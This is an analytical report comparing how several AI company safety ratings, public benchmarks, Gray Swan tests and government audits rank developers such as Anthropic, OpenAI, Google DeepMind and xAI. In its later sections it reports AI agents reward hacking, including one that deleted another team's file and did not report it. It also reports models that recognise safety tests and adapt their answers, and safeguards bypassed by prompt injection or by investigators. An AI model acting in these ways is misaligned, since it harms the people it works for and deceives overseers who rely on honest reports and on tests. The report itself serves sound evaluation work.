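The ratings from SaferAI and AI Lab Watch have the lowest correlation of the three pairs, at 0.68. A difference in coverage explains this better than the lack of a documented link between the two. SaferAI scores written policies and AI Lab Watch mostly scored other things, while the Index panel considers both.

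This test would miss some indirect effects. A reviewer who saw that SaferAI had put Anthropic first might have graded Anthropic's governance more generously. The institute also uses SaferAI's indicators, so a company that rewrote its framework to follow SaferAI's published suggestions could improve in both ratings.

### One missing model card

A single omission can lower a company's score in more than one rating. By mid-July 2025, xAI had not published a model card for Grok 3, then its main model. The grading sheets for the summer 2025 Index recorded no tests of Grok 3 for help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI research. xAI scored zero for risk assessment in the Index and 1% on AI Lab Watch.

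If the panel had given xAI the same D as Meta for risk assessment, xAI's overall Index score would have risen by 0.17 points. On AI Lab Watch, where risk assessment had the largest weight, matching Google DeepMind's 29% would have added about 7.6 points to xAI's total of 3.

The missing card had no such effect on SaferAI's rating, because SaferAI had stopped considering model cards. One of its criteria is whether a company's framework commits it to sharing test results with relevant outsiders. In June 2025 xAI scored 90% on this criterion, level with Anthropic and higher than OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. SaferAI thus gave xAI nearly full credit for promising to share results, while the other two raters marked it down for having published almost none.

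xAI released Grok 4 in July without a model card too, but by then the panel had finished grading. When the panel next graded the company, in winter 2025, xAI had disclosed more about its tests, and its risk assessment score rose from 0 to 1.18. Its score from SaferAI fell from 18% to 16% after it revised its framework. The two ratings moved in opposite directions because xAI had improved one document and weakened another.

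A missing model card can directly lower two of the three ratings, but not SaferAI's. A weaker framework is more likely to affect all three, because the framework is the only document SaferAI scores, has its own domain in the Index, and was part of the public record Stein-Perlman used.

### The same evidence and different grades

The panel's grades for Google DeepMind and Meta show that its reviewers did not simply copy SaferAI. In June 2025, SaferAI scored Meta's framework at 26% and Google DeepMind's at 22%. The reviewers had those figures but scored the two frameworks equally.

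The Future of Life Institute attributes the differences between its ratings and SaferAI's to the weights its reviewers chose. One reviewer reported putting more weight on treating and governing risk, reasoning that understanding a risk is of little use if nobody has the power to act on it. Readers can check this explanation against SaferAI's own figures. Google DeepMind scored 23% for treatment and 16% for governance, against Meta's 19% and 15%, but Meta was well ahead in identifying and analysing risks.

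Different weights alone could produce the panel's result. SaferAI gives treatment and governance half of the total weight between them, and that share would have to rise to about 81% for Google DeepMind to score the same as Meta. xAI would then also score about 20%, the same as the other two, which fits the panel's three identical scores. But it seems unlikely that the whole panel weighted the dimensions so unevenly. Letter grades are coarse, and some reviewers may have thought a 4-point difference too small to matter.

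The institute's reviewers also used a different standard from SaferAI, which scores how fully a framework covers each criterion. They graded how confident they were that the framework would prevent a catastrophe, with a C for moderate confidence and a D for low confidence. A framework could describe a threat in great detail and still leave a reviewer doubtful that the company would stop it.

The disagreement grew in winter 2025. After Google DeepMind published a new version of its framework, the panel raised the company's score from 1.50 to 2.45, while Meta's rose only to 1.62. Reviewers praised Google DeepMind for adding manipulation and misalignment to the risks it covered, and for running tests early enough to leave a safety margin. SaferAI objected that the company had removed some details, and kept the company's overall score at 20%.

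Some of Google DeepMind's rise probably had nothing to do with the new framework. Anthropic and OpenAI were still using the same versions as in the summer, yet their scores rose by 0.50 and 0.55. Two reviewers had joined the panel and the grading sheets had changed, and a rise of about half a grade point may be the normal effect of such changes. Google DeepMind's score rose by about 0.4 more than that.

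The new format may also have made the reviewers more independent of SaferAI. People who see a number before making their own estimate tend to stay close to it, an effect called anchoring. For the five companies that all three ratings cover, the correlation between the panel's framework scores and SaferAI's was 0.94 in summer 2025, when reviewers saw SaferAI's percentages. The correlation between the panel's winter scores and the scores SaferAI published in March 2026 was 0.79. Most of the drop comes from Google DeepMind's scores. With only five companies and a changed panel, the drop is weak evidence of anchoring.

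The reviewers judge independently, but errors in the evidence can still mislead them. If a company's framework promises something the company does not do, SaferAI and the panel will both give the company too much credit. SaferAI's criteria also influence what the reviewers notice, because the institute organises its summaries under SaferAI's headings. Both assessments could therefore miss a safeguard that fits none of those headings.

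### Evidence that only the institute uses

The Index also uses evidence that SaferAI's current ratings don't use and that is not documented as coming from AI Lab Watch. The institute surveys companies, draws on press investigations and benchmark tests of the models themselves, and analyzes whistleblowing policies with help from OAISIS, a nonprofit that supports insiders who want to report risks.

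Much of this evidence concerns things a company would prefer not to publicise. OpenAI released its whistleblowing policy only after journalists revealed that it stopped former employees from criticising the company. In summer 2025, reviewers also considered past retaliation against staff who raised concerns at Google DeepMind and Meta. They lowered the grades of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for lobbying against AI safety laws, and credited Anthropic for partly endorsing SB 1047, a proposed California safety law.

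Most of this material goes into two domains, current harms and governance. In summer 2025, the average score across these two domains was 3.25 for Anthropic, 2.35 for OpenAI, 1.75 for Google DeepMind, 1.68 for xAI and 1.25 for Meta. The order is the same as in the full Index, though Google DeepMind's lead over xAI almost disappears.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also led on current harms and governance in both later editions, so their place at the top does not rest only on their frameworks and model cards. The order of the other companies depends much more on which evidence counts. In winter 2025, xAI ranked fourth of eight overall but would have come last on those two domains alone, and Alibaba Cloud would have overtaken Meta.

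These domains are only a partly independent check. The same panel graded them, companies get credit in the governance domain for publishing their whistleblowing policies, and the survey answers come from the companies themselves.

### How much three related ratings are worth

A simple model shows why shared sources matter even when every rater uses independent judgement. Suppose that a company's score in each rating is the sum of three parts:

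score = practice + disclosure + rater's error

Practice is how well the company actually manages risk. Disclosure is how much better or worse its publications make that practice look. The rater's error is whatever is peculiar to one rater, such as a misread passage or an unusual choice of weights. Averaging several ratings reduces the rater's error, because one rater's mistakes partly cancel another's, but it does not reduce the effect of disclosure, which is the same for every rater who reads the same documents.

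Anyone who wants to know about practice has to treat the other two parts together as error. If k raters have errors of equal variance σ², and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the error in their average is σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k. For n fully independent raters it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent raters that the k raters are worth:

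n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In this model, ρ is the share of the error variance that comes from the companies' disclosure. Nobody has measured ρ for these ratings, but if it were 0.6, three raters would be equivalent to 3 / 2.2, or about 1.4, independent ones. They would be equivalent to 1.9 if ρ were 0.3, and to 1.1 if it were 0.9. A ρ of 0.6 would mean that disclosure contributes one and a half times as much variance as the raters' own errors.

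Adding more raters who read the same documents would not help much. At a ρ of 0.6, a fourth would raise the effective number of independent raters only from 1.36 to 1.43, and even a hundred raters would count as fewer than 1.7. An equally accurate fourth rater whose errors had a different source would raise the number to about 2.4, provided the average gave that rater enough weight.

Estimating ρ requires evidence other than the scores, because the same level of agreement between ratings is consistent with different values of ρ. The average rank correlation between the three ratings was 0.73 in July 2025. If practice were the only thing the ratings had in common, ρ would be 0, however closely they agreed. But if practice accounted for 33% of the variation in scores, disclosure for 40% and the raters' own errors for 27%, the correlation would still be 0.73 and ρ would be about 0.6.

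The model assumes that the raters are equally dependent on one another, but SaferAI reads far fewer kinds of document than the institute does. It also assumes that practice and disclosure are unrelated. If careful companies tend to publish more, disclosure is partly a sign of good practice, and the three ratings are stronger evidence than the formula implies.

The ratings may share an error on security against theft. Stein-Perlman thought Google was ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic but could not score this from public information, and the institute leaves out security spending for much the same reason. In June 2025 SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 63% for saying how secure its models should be, the highest score of the five companies, but 0% for describing the measures that would achieve this. If Google is ahead on security, all three ratings probably underrate it, and comparing them would not reveal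 the mistake.

### Scoring silence as zero

Disclosure affects ratings so strongly partly because raters usually give no credit for practices a company does not report. If two companies each follow six of ten recommended practices, but one publishes evidence of five and the other of only one, such a rater will give them 50% and 10%.

The choice of indicators can add to this effect. The Future of Life Institute selected indicators for which it found enough public evidence and meaningful differences between companies. This is sensible because indicators can't be scored without evidence, but it favours subjects on which some companies publish and others do not.

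A rater could avoid the assumption by giving each company a range. In the example, the more open company would get 50% to 100% and the other 10% to 100%. These ranges would reflect the available evidence, but they would overlap too much for the rater to rank the companies.

The institute's reviewers have not applied the zero strictly. Their grading scale in summer 2025 called for an F if a company had no safety framework, and Z.ai and DeepSeek both scored 0. Neither had published a framework by the next edition, but Z.ai scored 0.88 and DeepSeek 0.55. Reviewers gave Z.ai some credit for investing in its safety team and for promising to disclose information to regulators if a model exceeded its limit for unacceptable risk. Vague disclosure can also earn some credit. In its model card for Llama 4, Meta claimed to have tested for weapons and cyber risks but gave no results. It scored 1.0 for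 risk assessment in summer 2025, while xAI scored 0, though other indicators in that domain may explain part of the difference.

The best defence of scoring silence as zero is that disclosure is itself a safety practice. Outsiders cannot find the flaws in a test that a company keeps secret, and other developers cannot learn from an incident they never hear about. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that when a company states how much risk it will accept, outsiders can see if it later lowers its standards. Also, if raters assumed that a silent company was about average, any company with worse than average results would do best to hide them.

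These are good reasons to reward disclosure, but they do not show how much it should count. The Index has a separate domain for information sharing, yet openness also affects grades elsewhere. One of the six risk assessment indicators is how transparently a company describes its methods for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities, and one of the governance indicators is whether it publishes its whistleblowing policy. A secretive company therefore loses credit several times. That is appropriate for judging how far outsiders can trust a company, but it exaggerates the differences between companies in how likely their models are to cause harm.

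Some information should also stay private. In 2025 Anthropic kept a list of the weapons-related capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, and shared it only with selected organisations such as the AI Safety Institute. Publishing the list might help someone build a weapon. SaferAI allows for this in its criterion on publishing risk models by letting companies remove dangerous details. A rater could also give credit when a trusted outsider confirms having seen the private material.

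Companies can also be criticised for information that others don't disclose. For the summer 2026 Index, only OpenAI disclosed when its outside testing took place relative to its internal use of a model, admitting that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The Future of Life Institute then recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use beforehand, but made no such recommendation to the eight companies that had not disclosed their timing. OpenAI still came first for risk assessment, so the disclosure cannot have hurt it much, but another company could reasonably conclude that it was safer not to disclose such details.

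## Tests of the models themselves

The order only partly holds when outsiders test the models' behavior instead of reading what the companies wrote. Anthropic and OpenAI stay near the top in most tests, but Google DeepMind often ranks below developers that it beats comfortably in the ratings.

### Grades for current harms

The AI Safety Index includes some tests of the models themselves in its current harms domain, which the Future of Life Institute says covers "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes". The table gives the panel's grades in the last two editions.

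| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C− | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Z.ai | D | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D+ | C− |
| Meta | D+ | D− |
| DeepSeek | D+ | D− |
| xAI | F | F |
| Mistral | Not rated | F |

The top three are the same as in the full Index, but in summer 2026 Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both passed Meta. That does not show that their models behave better than Meta's, because only four of the domain's nine indicators are behavioural tests. The other five cover a company's products and policies: watermarks on AI-generated content, user privacy, military use, the company's record of serious incidents, and whether customers can remove a model's safeguards by training it further.

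Meta's new model, Muse Spark, had no score on any of the four behavioural benchmarks in summer 2026, so the company's D− must reflect the other indicators. Reviewers mentioned Meta's record on children's safety in particular. xAI's F is also due in large part to incidents, since its model did better than several others on the benchmarks.

The winter 2025 comparison between OpenAI and Google DeepMind has the same problem. OpenAI's GPT-5 beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on three of the four benchmarks, yet the panel gave Google DeepMind the better grade. Watermarking may be part of the reason. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google put hidden watermarks in text and images, while OpenAI only attached removable metadata to images. The institute also urged OpenAI to do more to prevent psychosis and suicide among users, and to be less adversarial towards alleged victims.

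The current harms domain matters more for the lower half of the Index than for the top. In summer 2026, Z.ai finished 0.23 grade points ahead of xAI overall. At least 0.17 of that lead came from current harms, because the domain is a sixth of the total and Z.ai's C− is at least a full grade point above xAI's F. On the other five domains, xAI, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud were roughly level.

### The four benchmarks

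A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers give to every model. The Future of Life Institute collected results from four:

- HELM Safety, run by Stanford, combines five tests. They cover resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its rules), social bias, simple harmful requests, a set of hostile prompts, and whether a model can refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones.
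- AIR-Bench, also run by Stanford, has 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories taken from regulations and company policies. The score is the share of requests that the model appropriately refuses.
- TrustLLM, developed by 45 research institutions, uses more than 30 datasets to measure truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics.
- The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, averages six tests on its AI Dashboard. They measure how well AI agents resist manipulation, whether a model refuses hazardous virology questions, how overconfident it is, whether it lies under pressure, and how much it deceives or harms others in two sets of text games.

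The table gives the results the institute retrieved in May 2026, with each company's rank in brackets. Higher scores are better on the first three benchmarks, and lower scores are better on the fourth. In the sums, each tied company gets the average of the ranks that the tied companies occupy.

| Company | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | AI Dashboard | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
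| Anthropic | 0.96 (3) | 0.86 (3=) | 0.62 (1) | 34.8 (1) | 8.5 |
| OpenAI | 0.97 (2) | 0.93 (2) | 0.58 (3=) | 42.3 (2) | 9.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (1) | 0.86 (3=) | 0.60 (2) | 56.3 (5) | 11.5 |
| Z.ai | 0.81 (6) | 0.94 (1) | 0.58 (3=) | 54.5 (4) | 14.5 |
| xAI | 0.87 (4=) | 0.77 (6=) | 0.57 (5=) | 47.1 (3) | 20 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.87 (4=) | 0.77 (6=) | 0.57 (5=) | 57.7 (6) | 23 |
| DeepSeek | 0.80 (7) | 0.78 (5) | 0.57 (5=) | 60.2 (7) | 25 |
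| Mistral | 0.67 (8) | 0.40 (8) | 0.50 (8) | 69.3 (8) | 32 |

Adding up ranks gives a tiny lead the same weight as a huge one. On TrustLLM, for example, seven of the eight companies are within 0.05 of each other. Still, the combined ranking is close to the overall order in the Index, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for these eight companies. Random orders would match this well only about 1% of the time. The benchmarks count toward the Index score, but that cannot explain much of the agreement. They would make up only about 7% of the overall score if reviewers weighted the nine indicators equally.

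Most of the disagreement concerns Google DeepMind, which ranks third of these eight in the Index and sixth on the benchmarks. Two of its benchmark scores look wrong. Its HELM Safety average leaves out a score of 0.00 on the test of social bias. Random guessing on that multiple-choice test would get about a third of the answers right, and Google's previous model scored 0.96, so the zero probably means that the scoring software could not read the new model's answers. Counting the zero would lower Google DeepMind's average to 0.70 and put it seventh. Leaving the bias test out for every company would put it sixth. Its reported AIR-Bench average of 0.77 is lower than all four scores it is based on, which is impossible for an average. The four scores suggest about 0.83, which would put it fifth. Google DeepMind is still sixth overall with the AIR-Bench score corrected and the bias test left out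 for every company.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI also depends on which tests are counted. OpenAI scored better on both Stanford benchmarks. On the AI Dashboard, where lower scores are better, nearly all of Anthropic's 7.5-point lead comes from the virology test, on which its model scored 42.3 and OpenAI's scored 84.0. Without that test, Anthropic would score 33.3 and OpenAI 33.9.

The panel called Alibaba Cloud's result "stronger than expected", which suggests that at least one reviewer had a lower opinion of the company beforehand and that the evidence could change it. Alibaba Cloud scored well partly because its model has no score on the Dashboard's test of manipulated agents, on which most models did badly. If only the other five Dashboard tests counted, the company would fall from fifth to seventh.

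Z.ai's first place on AIR-Bench also calls for caution. Every prompt in AIR-Bench violates a policy, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. On the HELM test that also checks for needless refusals, Z.ai's model scored 0.46, by far the lowest of the eight. The model may refuse many harmless requests, but that probably doesn't fully explain the low score, because it also scored lowest on simple harmful requests, where a model that refuses too readily should do well.

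Some of the ranked companies also contributed to these tests. The hostile prompts in HELM Safety come from Anthropic, and models from OpenAI and Meta judge most of the answers. Anthropic gained no visible advantage, as its model came joint fifth of eight on those prompts. It is harder to check from the scores whether OpenAI's judge favours OpenAI's models.

### The five shared companies

Winter 2025 is better for comparison with the three ratings because all four benchmarks then had results for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The table gives the scores reported by the Future of Life Institute and each company's rank among these five.

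| Company | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | AI Dashboard | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 38.8 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 51.8 | 8.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 67.8 | 13.5 |
| Meta | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 65.1 | 16 |
| xAI | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 55.0 | 16 |

This is the order that the three July 2025 ratings produce when their ranks are added up, except that Meta and xAI tie. The match is the clearest sign in the benchmark data that the ratings reflect something besides paperwork. But the benchmarks don't show the wide gap that the Index shows between the top three companies and the rest. Google's model scored almost the same as Meta's on HELM Safety and AIR-Bench, and came last of the five on the AI Dashboard.

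Some scores also changed quickly. Between November 2025 and May 2026, xAI's AIR-Bench score rose from 0.40 to 0.77 and DeepSeek's from 0.48 to 0.78, while OpenAI's stayed at 0.93. Z.ai's rose from 0.55 to 0.94, though its earlier score was for a smaller version of its model. One new release was enough to move a company from well behind to the middle or the top. A company's governance rarely changes that fast, so a benchmark ranking is a much more reliable guide to a company's current model than to the company itself.

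### Tests outside the ratings

Gray Swan, a US company that tests AI models for weaknesses, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. This public set of safety results covers 17 benchmarks and 78 models, several of them newer than any the Index has graded. One benchmark measures reward hacking, which means cheating to appear to have completed a task. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting this.

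The table gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, for the models whose results Gray Swan highlighted or the press reported.

| Model | Developer | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
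| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were among the worst, including those from Z.ai, Nvidia and the Chinese developer Moonshot. These results support the ratings that place OpenAI and Anthropic high and xAI low. They are weaker evidence about which of the two leaders is better, because the score is an average over 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would get 4%, so the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's two models could come from a single scenario.

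Google DeepMind's rank depends on which of its models is counted. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. In its announcement, Gray Swan (2026) reported cheating rates of 0.7% to 9.5% for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so Gemini 4 Neon cheated less often than at least one of them. Anyone ranking companies has to pick one model or average several, and depending on that choice, Google DeepMind could rank anywhere from just behind the leaders to last.

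Google DeepMind came first on another Gray Swan benchmark, which tests resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads, such as a web page. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, and Anthropic's models were close behind. The rate was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

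Gray Swan also tested 54 models to measure how often a single attempt got past their safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. For chemical misuse, the rate was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. For biological misuse, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%, respectively. These single-attempt rates are low, but iAfrica reports that the safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

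Gray Swan's tests avoid some of the problems with the ratings. Gray Swan keeps its questions private, so developers cannot train on them. In its public competitions, participants attack models without knowing which ones they are, so a company's reputation cannot influence them. In a November 2026 competition, more than 4,500 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8% of them. Attacks succeeded least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3%) and most often against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%).

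Gray Swan, however, has ties to companies it tests. It carries out private evaluations for AI developers, and it built 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, a company that SaferAI rates. Its list of changes for 2 December also includes a "Meta credit" on the reward-hacking benchmark, which may mean that Meta contributed to it. Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and has full editorial control over the findings. Favouritism towards Nvidia, at least, seems unlikely given its poor results. The tracker also overlaps with the Index's evidence, because the Future of Life Institute links the AI Dashboard's test of manipulated agents to a Gray Swan competition.

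### Government tests

Government institutes test both Western and Chinese models, but they do not publish everything they find. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute both tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release, but OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that government testers sometimes prefer to keep their full findings private. CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared DeepSeek's models with American ones in 2025, and NIST announced that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. The security finding agrees with DeepSeek's low position in the Index. But Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented the evaluation as a contest of "American vs. adversary AI". His framing doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it is a reason to want confirmation from a tester without a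 stake in the result.

CAISI's evaluation of a newer DeepSeek model is less informative about safety. The centre tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found its capabilities about eight months behind those of the best American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. A weaker model may be less dangerous even if its developer takes fewer precautions, so the result neither supports nor undermines DeepSeek's place in a safety rating.

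CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute have also examined models from Moonshot, which none of the three ratings covers. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concentrated on how useful that later model would be for cyberattacks, and neither evaluation tested how careful the company is.

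In spring 2026, staff of the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and tried to get help planning terrorist attacks. Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* reports that the safeguards of all four failed within 12 hours. The office did not say which chatbot produced which plan, and one exercise per chatbot would not be enough to rank them anyway. The result is still a useful check on the benchmark scores, because the investigators got past the safeguards of both Anthropic, whose model scored 0.96 on HELM Safety, and xAI, whose model scored 0.87.

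### A safe model and a careful company

A company's model can do well on safety tests even if the company is not careful in other ways. In summer 2026, Alibaba Cloud had the best HELM Safety score of the eight companies but received an F for risk assessment from the Index panel. A model may reliably refuse harmful requests even though its developer has published no serious tests of whether it could help build a weapon and has no plan for what to do if it could.

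The reverse is also possible, because a developer can control risks outside the model. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), from a research organisation that studies AI governance, divides current safeguards into three levels:

- Model: removing dangerous material from the training data, and training the model to behave safely.
- Deployment: monitoring how people use the model, and controlling who has access to it.
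- Governance: testing the model before release and using the results to decide how to release it.

Benchmarks mostly measure safeguards at the model level, so they may underrate a company that relies on monitoring or limits access. OpenAI's poor score on the virology test could be an example. The company told the Future of Life Institute that it has a monitoring system with a policy on biological content, and a test that counts only the model's own refusals might not reflect that.

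Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can no longer monitor its use, and the user can train the safeguards away. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral release the weights of their best models without protection against this, so their benchmark scores apply only to the unmodified versions. Z.ai's score of 0.94 on AIR-Bench is good news for a business that wants to run the model unmodified, but it offers little reassurance about deliberate misuse. Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI keep the weights of their best models private. Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick, its main model in winter 2025, but not those of Muse Spark.

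Developers may also train their models to do well on public tests. The rapid gains on AIR-Bench could mean that xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai made their models safer, or that they trained them on prompts similar to those in the test, and public scores alone cannot show which. Private tests can help. Z.ai's weak result on Gray Swan's reward-hacking benchmark raises some doubt that its gains reflect safer models, although cheating on a task is very different from answering a harmful request.

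A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, which summarises reporting by The Decoder, OpenAI has said that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. If more capable models are better at recognising tests, this effect would inflate the leading companies' results the most and overstate their advantage over the others.

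Capability could also affect the order more directly, since a stronger model may be better at understanding and following rules. The Center for AI Safety tried to avoid this by choosing tests whose scores correlate little with general ability. Google DeepMind's results are further evidence that capability is not the main explanation. It builds some of the most capable models in the world, but they did worse on the 2026 benchmarks than models from Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai.

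### The parts of the order that hold

The tests give good reason to place Anthropic and OpenAI above most other developers. Both led the combined benchmark rankings in both editions and Gray Swan's reward-hacking results, and Gray Swan's use of private questions makes it hard to attribute their success to documents or to training on the test. The tests give no such reason to place Anthropic above OpenAI. If Anthropic deserves first place, it must be mainly for its policies, governance and research, which these tests do not measure.

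Google DeepMind's third place is much less secure. The winter 2025 benchmarks support it, but the summer 2026 ones do not, and the company's results in Gray Swan's tests range from the best to the worst depending on the model and the test. The Index's wide gap between the top three companies and the rest therefore seems to reflect what companies disclose and how they are run more than how their models behave.

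The evidence for the lower places is uneven. Mistral came last of eight on all four benchmarks, which agrees with its place in the Index. DeepSeek also did badly on most of them. The 2025 benchmarks and the reward-hacking test support xAI's low position, but its 2026 benchmark scores were about average. Alibaba Cloud's model behaved better than the company's rating suggests, as did Z.ai's on some tests. Meta cannot be placed on the 2026 results because its only model with scores on all four benchmarks is Llama 4 Maverick, which the company has since replaced.

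## Audits of promises, disclosure and incidents

Researchers have also compared some of the same companies on how well their safety policies matched government advice in 2023, whether they had kept their promises to the White House by the end of 2024, and how much they disclosed about their models in 2025. All three comparisons include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. xAI, the fifth company covered by all three safety ratings, appears only in the 2025 comparison. Among the other four, Anthropic came first on policies and disclosure, OpenAI came first on promises, and Meta came last on all three.

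### The order before the ratings

The order at the top predates SaferAI's ratings, the AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch. On 27 October 2023, just before the first AI Safety Summit, the British government published 42 practices for frontier developers. Six companies released their safety policies the same day, at the government's request. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the policies with the practices in *Do Companies' AI Safety Policies Meet Government Best Practice?* (2023), published by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. A policy earned 2 points for each practice it met and 1 for each it might meet.

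Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. Google DeepMind led OpenAI by about 1 point out of 84, so the two were practically level. A year later, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both ranked Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta in the same order. xAI and the Chinese developers were not scored.

The pattern therefore cannot have started with the three ratings borrowing from one another. That does not make the 2023 result independent of them, because Zach Stein-Perlman, who later created AI Lab Watch, helped produce it. An early first place may also have given Anthropic a reputation that influenced later raters.

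Anthropic also led partly because it was the only company with a published policy for managing increasingly capable models, so it scored particularly well on those practices. Google DeepMind and OpenAI lost points because they were still writing theirs. Both have since published one, but Anthropic has stayed ahead of them in every edition of the three ratings, so publishing first cannot be the whole explanation.

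Meta lost most of its points on securing model weights and preventing misuse, both of which are much harder because it releases its weights for anyone to download. This is a real difference in practice, although people disagree about whether releasing weights is a mistake.

### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward people who report flaws, mark AI-generated content, report publicly on their models, study risks to society, and apply AI to society's greatest challenges. xAI and the Chinese developers did not sign.

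*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 indicators. A company got a point for an indicator if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two authors independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

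The table gives the number of indicators that the six highest-scoring companies satisfied. The third column leaves out the commitment on society's greatest challenges, and the last covers only the commitment on public reporting.

| Company | All indicators (30) | Without society's challenges (27) | Public reporting (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 (83.3%) | 23 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 24 (80.0%) | 24 | 7 |
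| Google | 23 (76.7%) | 21 | 6 |
| Microsoft | 22 (73.3%) | 20 | 5 |
| Amazon | 20 (66.7%) | 19 | 6 |
| Meta | 20 (66.7%) | 18 | 5 |

Wang and colleagues report in their results an average of 53.3% for all 16 companies, although two versions of their abstract give 52% and 54%. Apple came last with 13.3%.

Anthropic trails OpenAI by only one indicator here. OpenAI satisfied two of the three indicators for society's greatest challenges, which concern such things as research on early cancer detection and training for workers, while Anthropic satisfied none. Such efforts may be worthwhile, but they are weak evidence of how carefully a company manages the risks of its own models. Without these three indicators, Anthropic leads by 24 to 23. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, so neither lead means much.

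The study depends on disclosure as much as the safety ratings do. Wang and colleagues used no leaks, press reports or outside analysis, and they gave a zero where a company had disclosed nothing. Yet only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero for protecting model weights. Some of them may protect their weights well and have good reasons not to explain how.

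Public reporting is the exception, because publishing is what the companies promised to do. Anthropic was the only one of the 16 companies to satisfy all seven public reporting indicators. This is better evidence than its total score that Anthropic kept its word, but it covers only one promise.

A company could earn a point without keeping the spirit of its promise. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Stein-Perlman similarly said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that most companies technically met most of the commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta,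 for example, paid people for reporting flaws but excluded jailbreaks.

Companies earned some points for little more than membership. Every company got a point for belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Another point, for joining a forum that shares information about risks, went mostly to members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose six members are the six companies in the table.

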